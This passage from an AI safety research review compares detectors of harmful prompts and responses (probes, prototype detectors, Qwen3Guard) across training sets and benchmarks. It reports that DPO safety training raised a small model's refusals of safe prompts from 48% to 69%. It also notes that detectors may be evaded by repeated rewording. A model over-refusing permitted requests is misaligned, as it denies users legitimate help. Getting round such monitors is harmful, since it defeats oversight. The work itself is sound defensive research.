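| Aegis | 79.4 / 72.0 | 78.0 / 79.8 | 76.2 / 71.8 | 76.8 / 76.5 |
| ToxicChat | 89.5 / 74.5 | 82.4 / 78.5 | 87.4 / 77.8 | 82.4 / 80.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 97.4 / 90.6 | 96.1 / 94.6 | 96.9 / 93.3 | 92.2 / 88.1 |

Training on WildGuardMix instead of Aegis raises MLPM's F1 by 15 to 21 points and logistic regression's by 12 to 22. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, gains about as much as MLPM, a prototype detector, which supports the view that the training examples were the problem. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught at most 29% of prompts, while logistic regression trained on WildGuardMix caught 91% with a Llama model of the same size.

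The table does not show how many safe prompts the Aegis-trained detector flagged, but the number can be estimated for Llama. If MLPM caught 83% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, as it did on HarmBench, its F1 of 79.4% would imply about 50 false alarms among the 249 safe prompts, compared with 3 after training on WildGuardMix.

The reply is convincing, but it does not identify whether WildGuardMix's harmless look-alikes, its many examples or its wide range of attack styles make the difference. A developer could separate these by training on equally large samples of WildGuardMix with and without the look-alikes. WildGuardMix may also contain requests similar to those in XSTest and HarmBench, in which case the scores overstate how well the detector handles unfamiliar ones. Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest, still raised many false alarms on OR-Bench, so learning one collection of look-alikes does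 not guarantee success on another.

The most informative next experiment would be to run a WildGuardMix-trained prototype detector on the cleaned requests. If it flagged few of them but still flagged the originals, the objection that it has only learned the form of harmful requests would be much weaker.

### Results by harm category that do not measure detection

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained on general safety data, cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, and tested each result on all four. They measured how often a model helps with a harmful request after a jailbreak, not how often a detector recognises one, so their results do not supply the missing test of detection on new categories.

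This experiment compares four methods of changing the model's behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model's weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The other three steer the model by changing its hidden states as it generates text. DPO transferred best between categories, and training on a single category often made the model safer in general. Two of the steering methods had little effect, sometimes even on the category they were built from.

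Models trained with DPO to refuse one kind of harm also refuse others, which is consistent with a general harm component. But the models could also have become more cautious about everything. In a separate experiment with general safety data, DPO raised the smallest model's refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 48% to 69%, although it changed the two larger models' refusals by only 2 points. The weak steering results are not evidence against prototypes. One of the steering methods adds a difference of means to the hidden states, and a direction can separate two classes well even if adding it barely changes the model's answers.

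In another part of the study, Guan and colleagues tested detectors on an unseen dataset and attack style. They trained probes on 20,000 ordinary requests with their responses, then tested them on 829 responses that Qwen2.5-32B gave to jailbreak prompts. For comparison, they also tested Qwen3Guard, a ready-made guard model, and a 7-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on the same examples as the probes. They set each detector's threshold using separate jailbreak responses, aiming for a 1% false positive rate.

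| Detector | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe on the last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The probes still ranked harmful responses well above safe ones, a much better result than the collapse in *False Sense of Security*. This supports the view that a larger and more suitable training set helps. The fine-tuned language model learned from the same data and generalised even better, so reading hidden states did not improve accuracy here, though the probes needed less compute.

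However, detecting harmful responses is probably easier than detecting harmful requests, because a refusal and a set of working instructions look very different whatever the topic. The false positive rates are also a reason for caution about thresholds. Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe responses for choosing them, so a single false alarm amounted to 2%, and the probe that used the average over tokens flagged nearly four times as many safe responses as intended. Any of these detectors could also do much worse against someone who keeps rewording a request until it passes.
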